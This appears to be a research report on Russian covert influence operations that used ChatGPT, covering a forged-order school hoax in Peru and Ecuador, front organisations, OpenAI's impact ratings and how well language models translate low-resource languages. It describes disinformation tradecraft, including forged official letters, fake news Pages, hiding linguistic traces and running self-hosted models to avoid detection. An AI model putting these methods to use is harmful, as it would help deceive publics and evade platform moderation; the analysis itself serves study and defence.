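By the operators' own account, the Peruvian case began in May 2026, when they emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's Regional Directorate of Education. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a radical wing of the Ukrainian nationalist movement, whose armed followers massacred tens of thousands of Polish civilians during the Second World War. Moscow has long used his name to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state.

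According to BlackSeaNews, the instructions reached schools on 21 May and called for events of 10 to 15 minutes honouring three Ukrainian political figures. The events were to mark a "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity", which the operators had made up. The United Nations marks a World Day for Cultural Diversity on 21 May, so the invented day may have sounded familiar to head teachers. The request was also small enough for a school to meet in one morning assembly.

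The operators reported that some schools held the events and sent back photographs. They also said they had placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish media that accused Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America.

Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026) ("Piskorski, Braun and the Russian provocation"), from a Polish foundation that studies disinformation, describes how the story spread to Poland. On 2 July Mateusz Piskorski published "Zelensky as Bandera's successor", an article about an event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in Lima, in the periodical *Myśl Polska*. According to Peruvian press reports, the school had presented pupils with the figures of Bandera, President Zelensky and Symon Petliura, who led Ukraine during its brief independence after the First World War. Piskorski accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting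 a nationalist version of their country's history.

OpenAI found stories in the Peruvian and Polish press that matched the operators' account. Some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The "Braun" in Disinfo Digest's title is presumably Grzegorz Braun, who sits in that parliament, but OpenAI may have meant a different member.

According to BlackSeaNews, the hoax came to light about two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. Piskorski's article appeared before then, when readers had no obvious reason to doubt that the instructions were genuine.

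| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Schools received fake instructions | The operators' reports; the education ministry's warning |
| The Dark Clark operators sent them | The operators' reports, which OpenAI appears to accept |
| Schools held the events | The operators' reports; Peruvian press coverage of at least one school |
| Schools sent photographs to the operators | The operators' reports |
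| Stories appeared in Peru and Poland | OpenAI found them |
| The operators got those stories published | The operators' reports |
| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacted | OpenAI found the reaction in some of the stories |

The weakest steps in the table are the ones that credit the operators. Piskorski cited Peruvian press reports, so he could have written his article without any contact with the operators. Peruvian journalists could also have heard about the events from parents or teachers.

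The operators might have claimed another group's hoax, since they asked ChatGPT for incidents to claim. OpenAI evidently doesn't think so, because it calls the episode "the Russian fake". Details the operators recorded would be good evidence that they sent the emails if they recorded them before the ministry's warning, since later details could have come from the news.

In Lima, a forged letter led a school to teach pupils about Bandera. Czechoslovak officers used a similar method in Guinea in 1965, but they staged an incident first to prepare the ground for a forged letter. The Lima story was hard to rebut because a reporter who visited the school could truthfully write that pupils had learned about Bandera there. The false part was who had ordered the lesson, which only the education authorities or the embassy could easily check.

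The case also complicates Kolga's claim about a focus on Latin America. Bandera means little to most Peruvians, but he is a source of tension between Poland and Ukraine, and OpenAI noted that the fake drew on and added to that tension. The Peruvian schools may have been partly a setting for a story that would do more damage in Poland. CopyCop had similarly used African bylines and outlets for stories not aimed at Africans.

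### Ecuador and the forgeries

In Ecuador, the school trick concerned domestic politics. According to BlackSeaNews, fake instructions from the education authorities led some schools to organise a ceremonial oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. Noboa had announced an alliance with Prince against organised crime in 2025, so the instructions combined a real, contested policy with an absurd demand. The oath caused a scandal in regional media, and the education minister condemned it.

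The minister's reaction is better evidence of reach than anything the operators wrote, since the minister had no reason to make them look good. It shows that the story had become big enough for the government to answer, but not how many Ecuadorians blamed Noboa for the oath.

According to Antoniuk, the operators also had ChatGPT write audio scripts and forge documents that were meant to look like leaks, and part of this material spread on the internet. Some of the claims drew enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. A language model is useful for this kind of forgery because a Russian speaker writing in Spanish might not notice a clumsy phrase that could reveal a supposed government letter as fake.

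It is less clear whether ChatGPT wrote the emails to schools. BlackSeaNews reports that the operators used AI to create high-quality Spanish content, and that OpenAI thought AI had significantly improved the naturalness, scale and speed of such operations. This would strongly support Kolga's claim about language barriers, but BlackSeaNews took its account from another Ukrainian site, which had taken it from a third. Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny quote OpenAI making a more modest claim, that the operators used AI "to make some of the workflows easier".

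### The Social Research Center

The operation's most elaborate part was a front organisation, the Social Research Center. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators appear to have controlled it through the persona Mia Clark. According to Lautman, who writes a newsletter on Russian influence, they used her name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work.

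OpenAI found no sign that the researchers knew they were working for a Russian group, and believes they did their research in good faith. Some staff of the Ghanaian troll operation said they hadn't known who they were working for either. The operators deceived the researchers too, so finding one of their names on the center's website doesn't mean that person knowingly helped a Russian group.

OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center, far fewer than an AI-assisted site such as DCWeekly produces. The center's staff appear to have produced most of the content themselves. Many of the articles contained original research, and most were not fakes. An article based on original research is also much harder to expose as a fake than a rewritten news story.

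OpenAI considers the center the most complex front identity it has disrupted in two and a half years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Another front from the same summer took much less work. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute published copied research and credited articles to researchers who had not written them, according to Lautman. An academic who found their name on such an article could expose the institute with one email. The Social Research Center faced less of this risk because its authors were real and had written their own work.

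It is unclear why a campaign against Ukraine needed research on Indian communities in Latin America. The subject may have been a cover, chosen because nobody would connect it with Moscow. A research institute also gives its managers reasons to commission interviews, contact officials and learn about local politics. AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, says the operators used the center for covert activities, but articles on the Indian diaspora are not in themselves disinformation.

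Prigozhin's organisation had overcome language barriers by hiring local people. The operators behind Mia Clark still hired local people to write the Spanish, even though large language models were available, which matters for Kolga's argument. AI may have helped them behind the scenes, since managers who prompted in Russian presumably had to communicate with their staff in another language. ChatGPT could easily translate for them, as it apparently did for the operation that sent instructions to German-speaking helpers in 2025, but no published evidence shows that it translated Mia Clark's messages.

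### The possible link to Politology

OpenAI reported signs of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology, the network that grew out of Prigozhin's operations and that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly controls. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific organisation.

The most specific sign of a connection to Politology is that the operators claimed credit for activities others had already linked to it. These included graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and an invented story that he had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. The story suited an audience that knew Milei for his devotion to his dogs and his campaign promise of deep cuts in public spending. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

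Politology had paid for articles in Argentina and sent a team to Bolivia in 2024, and Dark Clark tried to influence politics in both countries. Politology's staff also paid for graffiti and circulated forged letters.

All of this is consistent with a shared organisation, but none of it proves one. The claims about Milei come from people who habitually took credit for other people's work. If they asked ChatGPT for incidents to claim, they could have picked up the collars and the graffiti from press reports about Politology. Their claims would be much stronger evidence if they had made them before those reports.

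The questions about Politology and Wagner are also ambiguous. An employee might want to know how much outsiders had found out after the leak of internal documents in February. A rival contractor might be interested in a competitor, and someone writing inflated reports might be looking for material. An insider would be unlikely to ask a chatbot for basic facts about their employer, but might naturally ask what the press was saying about it.

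The ChatGPT invoices from the Central African Republic connect Politology to ChatGPT, but Lautman notes that the investigators did not establish a link between those accounts and Dark Clark. She treats the connection between the two operations as possible. BlackSeaNews states as fact that Politology ran the campaign, which goes beyond OpenAI's evidence.

If Politology ran Dark Clark, the operation probably answered to Russian foreign intelligence. Without that link, investigators know only that people working from Russia wrote reports for a superior and spent much of their effort on discrediting Ukraine. This does not identify the sponsor, but it was probably in or close to the Russian state, because few private clients would pay for such work in Lima.

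### The Category Five rating

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. Category Five covers amplification by prominent people, and the reaction from the Polish member of the European Parliament fits that description.

Category Five seems a better choice than Category Six, although one could argue for Six because schools in two countries acted on the operators' instructions and a ministry issued a warning. But the schools were obeying what looked like an order from their own authorities, not responding to a story that had spread, and the ministry was responding to the fraud. The scale was not designed, however, for operators who create the event they want the press to cover.

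"First" applies only to OpenAI's own cases. Dark Clark is not the first Russian operation of the AI period to reach prominent politicians. In 2023, members of the US Congress repeated DCWeekly's false story about Zelensky's yachts, which would meet the same definition.

Dark Clark's rating is still well above those of the other Russian operations in OpenAI's reports. Stop News was rated Category Two, Fish Food at the top of Category Three and No Bell at the low end of Category Four. The highest-rated operation was therefore the one that apparently relied least on AI for its content. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the rating reflects the reach of an operation's most successful story, not its average one. But OpenAI sees a similar pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed since 2024. Those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further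 than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", shows this in a single case. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles on roughly a dozen sites, one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

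According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Kolga made a similar point about Russia, but in Dark Clark, local staff did much of that work.

OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That fits the Russian case well, since the StB could have forged a letter from a school authority in the 1960s and Prigozhin's companies were paying unwitting writers by 2020. AFP instead called the report an example of how states can use AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale". Dark Clark is a poor example of mass-scale propaganda because it consisted of some 60 articles, a few forgeries and a set of emails to schools.

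This is some evidence that AI has not transformed Russian work in Latin America, though a company that sells AI has an interest in playing down AI's role. The quotation is also consistent with AI saving time on reports and translation, which would let the same people run more projects. That benefit would not be visible in any single forged letter.

### Trolling Stone, a Russian-language operation for a private cause

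The clearest case of Russian speakers using AI to write for Latin American readers probably had nothing to do with the Russian state. In the same February report that covered No Bell, OpenAI described an operation, which it called "Trolling Stone", to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested in 2025.

Some of the accounts' activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and some probably also came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who had ties to a for-hire operator, wrote prompts in English, while the others mainly used Russian. OpenAI did not list Russia among the places of origin.

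The operators began by registering six Facebook Pages on 14 and 15 October 2025. The Pages posed as Argentine news outlets, and the operators filled them with short AI-written articles about general news. One of them, *El Horizonte*, claimed to have an editorial office in Argentina, but Facebook showed that its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

They then used ChatGPT to translate articles about the Rudnev case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. They posted these on the Pages and on Facebook, YouTube and Medium accounts devoted to the case. Other accounts in the network commented on the articles, so most of the praise came from the operation itself. A few of the articles appeared on Argentine news websites. At least one was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em dashes, as the No Bell operators also did.

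The name comes from a dispute with the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The operators replied with comments under the magazine's posts about music, including one about a singer on its cover. Some comments linked to an article that supposedly refuted the magazine's reporting and carried the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. A Russian-speaking user in the network had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it was published.

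The operators used ChatGPT to manage one another as well as to reach a Spanish-speaking public. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. The instructions covered how many posts to publish each day and how to make the fake accounts convincing. The user in Pakistan had received another set of instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each account and daily progress updates.

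The obvious beneficiaries of the operation were Rudnev and his followers. Its content praised Rudnev, denied that he had done anything wrong and criticised the Argentine legal system for prosecuting him. Some of the Russian-speaking users also asked for promotional material for women's groups, with references to yoga, meditation and shamanism. Press reports have described such activities as a way to recruit for the alleged cult, although OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were. The operation's fake local news outlets, planted articles and attacks on Argentine institutions were much like the campaigns attributed to Politology, and an investigator who saw only the Facebook Pages and the Russian prompts might well have suspected Moscow.

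A small private group used AI to turn Russian text into Spanish articles that regional news outlets in Argentina published. A state-backed operator could do the same. But publication brought the group little visible attention. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four only because of the articles on news sites.

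## How well AI crosses language barriers

AI helps Russian operators cross language barriers, as Kolga said, but the clearest cases involve French, Spanish and English, for which translators were already easy to find. The best models can also handle widely spoken African languages such as Hausa. They have improved quickly in languages with little text online, such as Quechua, but are much less reliable in them. Text that readers understand may still sound foreign to them, a problem one Russian operation had in 2026 even in English.

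### Training text and translation scores

A language model learns a language from examples, most of which come from the web. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) estimated that about 41 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive, were in English, 4.7 percent in Spanish, 4.6 percent in French and 2.5 percent in Portuguese. Guarani, the main indigenous language of Paraguay, and Quechua each had about 0.001 percent. If a model were trained on the whole archive, its training data would include several thousand Spanish pages for every page in Quechua.

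African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion non-English web documents, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, measured how this shortage affects translation. They had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three of the models also acted as judges, comparing each result with the original and scoring how much of the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. The published scores run from 0 to 1. The judges favoured models from their own makers only very slightly. Using the same sentences made the scores comparable across languages, and the judges only had to read English. Three professional linguists also scored 300 of the round trips, and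 their average scores correlated well with the judges' (r = 0.78).

Translation scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in text went with a roughly equal gain in score. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 with only 0.003 percent of the pages. The researchers point to its status as an official EU language, which brings investment and professionally translated documents. Quechua and Bambara have no comparable supply of such documents.

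Round-trip translation is an indirect test because a model can make a mistake when translating out of English and undo it when translating back. The final English then looks fine even though the intermediate translation was odd. The test also starts from English, while Russian operators often start from Russian.

Older measures compare a machine translation with a human one. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two share, and chrF counts the character sequences. Both run from 0 to 100, but a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 percent of the sentences are right. Both can also give a good translation a lower score because it uses different words. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that agreement between automatic scores and human judgement varied dramatically by language.

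### Spanish, Portuguese, French and English

The models that Burkert and colleagues tested, including weak ones, averaged 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.87 for French. Both scores are about 4.5 on the judges' five-point scale, between "mostly preserved" and "fully preserved". The averages come from the 50 hardest sentences in the set, many with irony or hints that translators easily lose, so the meaning of a plain news story should be better preserved. An operator could use almost any recent model for these languages.

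But Russia could already work in these languages, for example through RT's Spanish service and Politology's translation desk. For organisations like these, AI mostly saves time and wages. It helps small teams without translators more, and Stop News was apparently one of them.

### Swahili, Hausa and Amharic

Operators could get machine translation for widely spoken African languages before chatbots became popular. In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, a free translation model covering about 200 languages. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes smaller versions of it for languages including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Somali and Lingala. Large language models can also write new text, change its tone or answer comments.

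Azime and colleagues compile results from AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages, including the three in the heading above. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 67.0 in the African languages and 81.0 in English. The gap was widest in translation, where it scored 47.3 against 73.1. Models were worse at writing an African language than at sorting or understanding texts in one. Scores were highest in Swahili and lowest in Wolof, the main language of Senegal.

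Newer models have narrowed the gap, at least for understanding. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official statistics, in English and four Nigerian languages. It used the same questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, which made it possible to separate errors caused by the language from errors caused by missing knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

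| Language of the question | About the UK | About the US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |

The British and American columns show the effect of language best, because the models often had those facts already. Asking in Hausa instead of English lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with changes ranging from a six-point loss to a three-point gain. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy.

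That difference affects operators who want to avoid detection. CopyCop's operators ran a small modified Llama model on their own equipment, where OpenAI could not see them. Qwen3 is also free to download, but it did badly in these languages despite being far larger than CopyCop's model. Afolabi and colleagues tested two small Llama models that developers had adapted to African languages, and the models were about half as accurate on the Nigerian questions in Yoruba as in English. An operator working in Hausa or Yoruba may have to choose between good language and privacy, a choice that hardly matters in French.

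*NaijaFacts* tests short factual answers, and a model that understands a question in Hausa may still write clumsy Hausa. Burkert and colleagues' translation test is closer to what a propagandist needs, but it leaves out Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. It includes Tigrinya, which is related to Amharic and uses the same script. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, scored 0.77 in Tigrinya, close to its average of 0.82 across all 29 languages. Amharic has more speakers and more text online, so GPT-5.5 probably handles it at least as well. OpenAI has released newer models since these tests.

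### Bambara, Quechua and other languages with little text

The average score was 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani. A score of 0.30 is about 2.2 on the judges' scale, close to the level where a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. GPT-5.5 did much better, scoring 0.64 for Quechua, 0.74 for Guarani and 0.67 for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. At 0.64, the model usually got the main point across but lost something important fairly often.

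The gap between well-supported and poorly supported languages is narrowing as new models come out. The trend by release date shows the average score rising from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten least-supported languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine best-supported languages other than English, which reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models averaged about 0.74 in the ten least-supported languages.

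The best systems in a 2021 translation contest scored 34.3 for Quechua, 33.6 for Guarani and 28.3 for Aymara, another Andean language. These are chrF scores, so they cannot be compared with the round-trip scores. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) reports that adding artificial training text raised scores by 0.7 points for Quechua, 2 for Guarani and 4 for Aymara. Specialised work on these languages still produces fairly small gains.

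*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages. On the average of BLEU and chrF, two automatic measures of translation quality, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 26.9 and the worst 12.0. Even the weakest models got about 19 or 20 on chrF, so scores at the bottom of the range represent very little real translation. No model combined high scores with steady results across the languages, so an operator could not assume that a model good at Twi would be good at Dagbani. Bible verses are also a poor guide to political posts, and nobody rated the translations by hand.

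*Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) has the most informative figures for Bambara, which are ratings of text that AI models wrote. The models are old, but the ratings differ greatly between them.

| Language and model | Readability and naturalness, out of 7 | Rated grammatically correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bambara, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.1 | 82% |
| Bambara, GPT-4o | 3.7 | 20% |
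| Hausa, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1 | 38% |
| Hausa, GPT-4o | 5.7 | 59% |

Claude was far better in Bambara, and GPT-4o was better in Hausa. A Russian operator who reads neither language couldn't easily tell which model was better and might publish nonsense for weeks. The ratings aren't reliably comparable across languages, since Hausa and Bambara speakers may have different standards.

Some languages have no public test of how well AI handles them. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan to create one for two forms of Oshiwambo, the home language of about half of Namibia's households. Politology circulated a forged letter in Namibia before the 2024 election, so Russian interest in a country doesn't depend on good AI support for its languages.

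Schroeder and colleagues point out that the shortage of text that limits automated propaganda in a language also weakens automated moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts. A post in bad Bambara might get past a platform's filters even if readers in Bamako notice the mistakes. Operators can also mix languages, switch to French or ask a local person to fix the text.

### The "Svetofor coalition"

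In August 2026 an odd English phrase helped to expose the origins of articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. An article about Germany called the former government of socialists, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the *Ampelkoalition* and English speakers the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic original.

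The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the website's articles, which it did not write. They told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Readers who followed a link from one of these posts could land on a page with a Russian word in the middle of an English sentence. The site's copied research, which made up 34 of the 36 expert articles that OpenAI checked, avoided the language problem altogether.

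Other parts of the operation had similar trouble. One user generated a profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel described as offering "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A report on Germany referred to the country as "she", which may be a trace of Russian, where the word for Germany is feminine. Some English writers also call countries "she", so the pronoun is weak evidence by itself.

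English and German are among the languages with the most training text, so a good model could easily have avoided "Svetofor". The operators either used a poor translation tool or used one carelessly, and apparently nobody with good English checked the result. The Stop News operators had the same problem with a French caption. Bambara translations would need checking more, because models are less reliable in that language, but someone who could check them would be harder to find in Moscow.

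Round-trip tests can miss this kind of mistake. A model might translate a phrase word for word into Quechua, where it sounds absurd, and then word for word back into perfect English. Judges, who see only the English, would give it full marks. A high score is therefore good evidence that the meaning can be recovered, but weak evidence that a local reader would think another local wrote the text.

A second test by Burkert and colleagues measured how well AI models spot grammatical errors. Linguists wrote 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error, and chose the ones most likely to fool AI models. On a scale from –1 to 1, where guessing scores 0, the best model scored only 0.36, and the models tended to accept faulty sentences. But the models that the researchers rechecked on more ordinary errors scored between 0.68 and 0.94. An operator can probably use AI to catch common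 mistakes, but not the subtle ones that educated native speakers notice.

Sounding local also takes knowledge of the place. When Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, it answered 98 percent of those on politics correctly and 96 percent of those on culture, but only 26 percent of those on official statistics. An AI-written article will usually name the right president and is more likely to get the birth rate wrong, an error that far fewer readers would notice than a strange idiom.

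The institute denies wrongdoing and says that other people's use of its publications is not evidence that it cooperated with them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). An American professor whom the site listed as an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute or to several people in Israel who appear to have represented it. The Slavic word alone would not identify Russia, but the accounts' origin and the Russian prompts are much stronger evidence.

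The campaign was aimed mainly at Western audiences, so it gives no direct evidence about Africa or Latin America. Most of the comments were in English, one user wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), and other channels focused on the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Its social media posts typically got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Unless many of those followers were fake, awkward language did not deter all readers.

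### The languages people speak and hear

In documented cases, Russian operators used AI mostly for English and French in Africa and for Spanish in Latin America. The only African language in these cases is Swahili, in CopyCop's *Habari Afrika*, where the use of AI is very likely but unconfirmed. None of the cases clearly involves Hausa, Amharic, Bambara, Quechua or Guarani. This may be because the operators chose other languages, or because AI companies and researchers can more easily spot campaigns in languages they read.

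Gaps in AI's language coverage make little difference to most campaigns in Latin America, because Spanish and Portuguese reach the great majority of people. Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million people whose mother tongue was a form of Quechua, and many of them also speak Spanish. An operator might still want to use Quechua to win a particular community's trust, but would not need it to reach the country as a whole.

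In much of Africa the mismatch is larger. Ghana has more than 80 languages, and an English article on a news site does not reach people who get their news in Twi or Dagbani. In the Central African Republic, where Politology's coordinator used ChatGPT for press reviews, most people speak Sango, which *M-GATE*, *NaijaFacts* and AfroBench-Lite do not include.

Even so, operators may not need AI to write in those languages, because stories also pass from social media into broadcasts. A presenter who picks up a false story in French and retells it in Sango has translated it for them, so they only have to translate the story from Russian into French, which is the easy part. The retelling also removes awkward phrases that might have given the author away.

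Because radio is so widely used, speech matters at least as much as text. Voice messages sent by phone can also reach people who speak a language but seldom read it. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the use of WhatsApp in party campaigns in Ghana and Nigeria and by opposition supporters in Zimbabwe.

Russian operators used a French-speaking AI newsreader in the Stop News videos, and the Dark Clark operators had ChatGPT write scripts for audio recordings. None of the documented Russian cases described so far includes synthetic speech in an African language. The synthetic voices promoting Ethiopia's claim to sea access had no reported link to Russia. The technology is within reach, since researchers were already making synthetic voice recordings in African languages by mid-2025 to train speech-recognition systems.

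Investigators could easily miss such recordings. To search radio broadcasts or voice messages on a large scale, they need software that turns speech into text. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested 37 models on an hour of clear studio recordings and found none ready for everyday use. A crackling broadcast or a message recorded in a market would be harder to transcribe. For now, finding a fake voice in Bambara depends largely on a Bambara speaker hearing it, becoming suspicious and reporting it.

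## Whether AI makes propaganda fit its audience better

As Kolga said, Russian operators use AI to tailor messages to particular countries and groups, though the plans leaked in 2026 were mostly for Europe and Armenia. There is little sign that they tailor messages to individual readers, and the largest experiment on this suggests they would gain little by doing so. The main experiments don't show whether a localised article persuades people in Accra or La Paz better than a plain translation.

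### Localisation and microtargeting

Suppose an operator wants Kenyans to blame Western sanctions for food prices. A localised article might quote the price of maize flour in Nairobi and attack a Kenyan minister, and every reader would see the same text. With microtargeting, an unemployed graduate in Mombasa would get one version and a retired teacher in Nakuru another. The operator would need personal data on both, and a way to send each a different text, such as paid advertising, private messages or a chatbot. Localisation requires only knowledge of the country, which an AI model can supply if the operator lacks it.

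Kolga's words fit localisation better than microtargeting, because he spoke of "different audiences" and then immediately mentioned regions and languages. Ukrinform's introduction to the interview comes closer to microtargeting, but the journalist, not Kolga, wrote that AI adapts messages faster to "specific audiences".

The documented cases also show localisation. DCWeekly's operators told a model to favour Republicans, the No Bell user asked for material about court cases in Kenya, and the school hoax in Peru imitated an order from the local education authority. Nearly all of this material was public and looked the same to everyone who opened it. A platform's algorithm may show a post mainly to people who are likely to agree with it, which gives operators some targeting without extra work, but the operators don't write a new text for each reader.

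Operators invent detailed individuals, usually to pose as the people writing posts. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes two women created by the Social Design Agency, the firm behind much of Doppelganger. One was a German who complained that her country's industry needed cheaper energy, and the other was an American of the same age who objected to spending taxpayers' money on Israel and Ukraine. According to the newsletter writer pdjukes in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, leaked instructions covered how to give such characters biographies and grievances. The characters are tailored to a country, and anyone there might come across them.

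The agency set quotas for each country and platform, and its bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. At that volume, the bots presumably posted the same texts many times, which is close to the opposite of microtargeting.

### The Doppelganger documents

Kolga's evidence of intent comes from the FBI's investigation of the Doppelganger campaign. In September 2024 an FBI agent asked a US court for permission to seize 32 domains that the campaign had used. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) has internal Russian records attached as exhibits.

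According to Kolga, Russia's presidential administration issued documents telling Russian agencies to monitor the information space of Western countries, find the topics most likely to divide people, and deepen those divisions with disinformation, deepfakes and other tools. This is roughly right, but many of the records came from a contractor, the Social Design Agency, including its project proposals and its notes from meetings with Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, and other officials. The FBI agent testified that the administration directed and controlled the company. Even so, a contractor's proposal isn't an order from the Kremlin, and some may never have gone ahead.

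The proposal closest to Kolga's description is "International Conflict Incitement". It aimed to increase internal tensions in countries allied with the United States, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024). Euromaidan Press' *Russia conducts large-scale psychological warfare in Europe, FBI dossier reveals* (2024) adds that it targeted France and Germany. The agency wanted to influence existing conflicts and create artificial ones, using fake articles, influencers, and targeted posts and comments.

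To find the divisive topics, the agency watched people who already had an audience. It kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers around the world, about a fifth of them in the United States. Some readers took this as a list of recruits, which the American blog emptywheel (2024) calls a "wild misreading", partly because the agency's idea of working with influencers included circulating their real comments. That seems right, since someone who wants to know what annoys Texans can learn a lot by reading popular Texans without contacting them.

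The agency's plans for the United States singled out Hispanic Americans, Jewish Americans and video gamers, according to emptywheel's *The Doppelgänger Dossier*. DFRLab found websites aimed at LGBTQ+ people, farm workers in Texas and Jewish Americans. The agency also told its staff to use "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information", quoted in The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*. Like the StB's officers in the 1960s, they were supposed to start from something the reader already knew to be true.

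AI appears only briefly in the affidavit's summary of the campaign's methods, as a tool the operators used to make some of their paid advertisements. The documents are therefore strong evidence that the agency tailored propaganda, but weak evidence that it used AI to do so. Kolga's statement to Ukrinform that AI increasingly supports this strategy is his own assessment.

He also said the strategy was for Western countries, but the US Department of Justice named Mexico among Doppelganger's targets, along with Germany and Israel.

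The Israeli campaign shows how the agency adapted an international plan to one country. Doppelganger had four general messages in 2023: the war was ending, Ukraine needed a new government, America should get out of Europe, and sanctions on Russia hurt the whole world. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports that the agency used only the first two in Israel and added local worries. Its posts claimed that NATO weapons sent to Ukraine were ending up with Hamas, and that Ukraine was forcibly conscripting Israelis. In June 2023 its suggested topics included doubts about whether Israel could rely on American protection.

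Localising propaganda mostly means choosing which lines to drop and which fears to use, which mainly takes judgement about the country. A language model can help with these choices as well as with the writing. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, reports that the agency's strategists and propagandists use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country. Her article draws on hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration. This report is the most direct support for Kolga's claim that Russia uses AI to adapt its propaganda, because it concerns the choice of message and not just its translation.

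Hundreds of people on the same team still fabricate stories in several languages. They include Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, Moscow's university for diplomats. This fits a broader finding in Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) that networks linked to Russia and China have used AI to boost their existing tactics.

### The plans that leaked in 2026

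A second set of the agency's files became public in May 2026. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) reported on several dozen documents that the Estonian news site Delfi had obtained. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform had already reported on some of them. Bloomberg's reporters counted 73 files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

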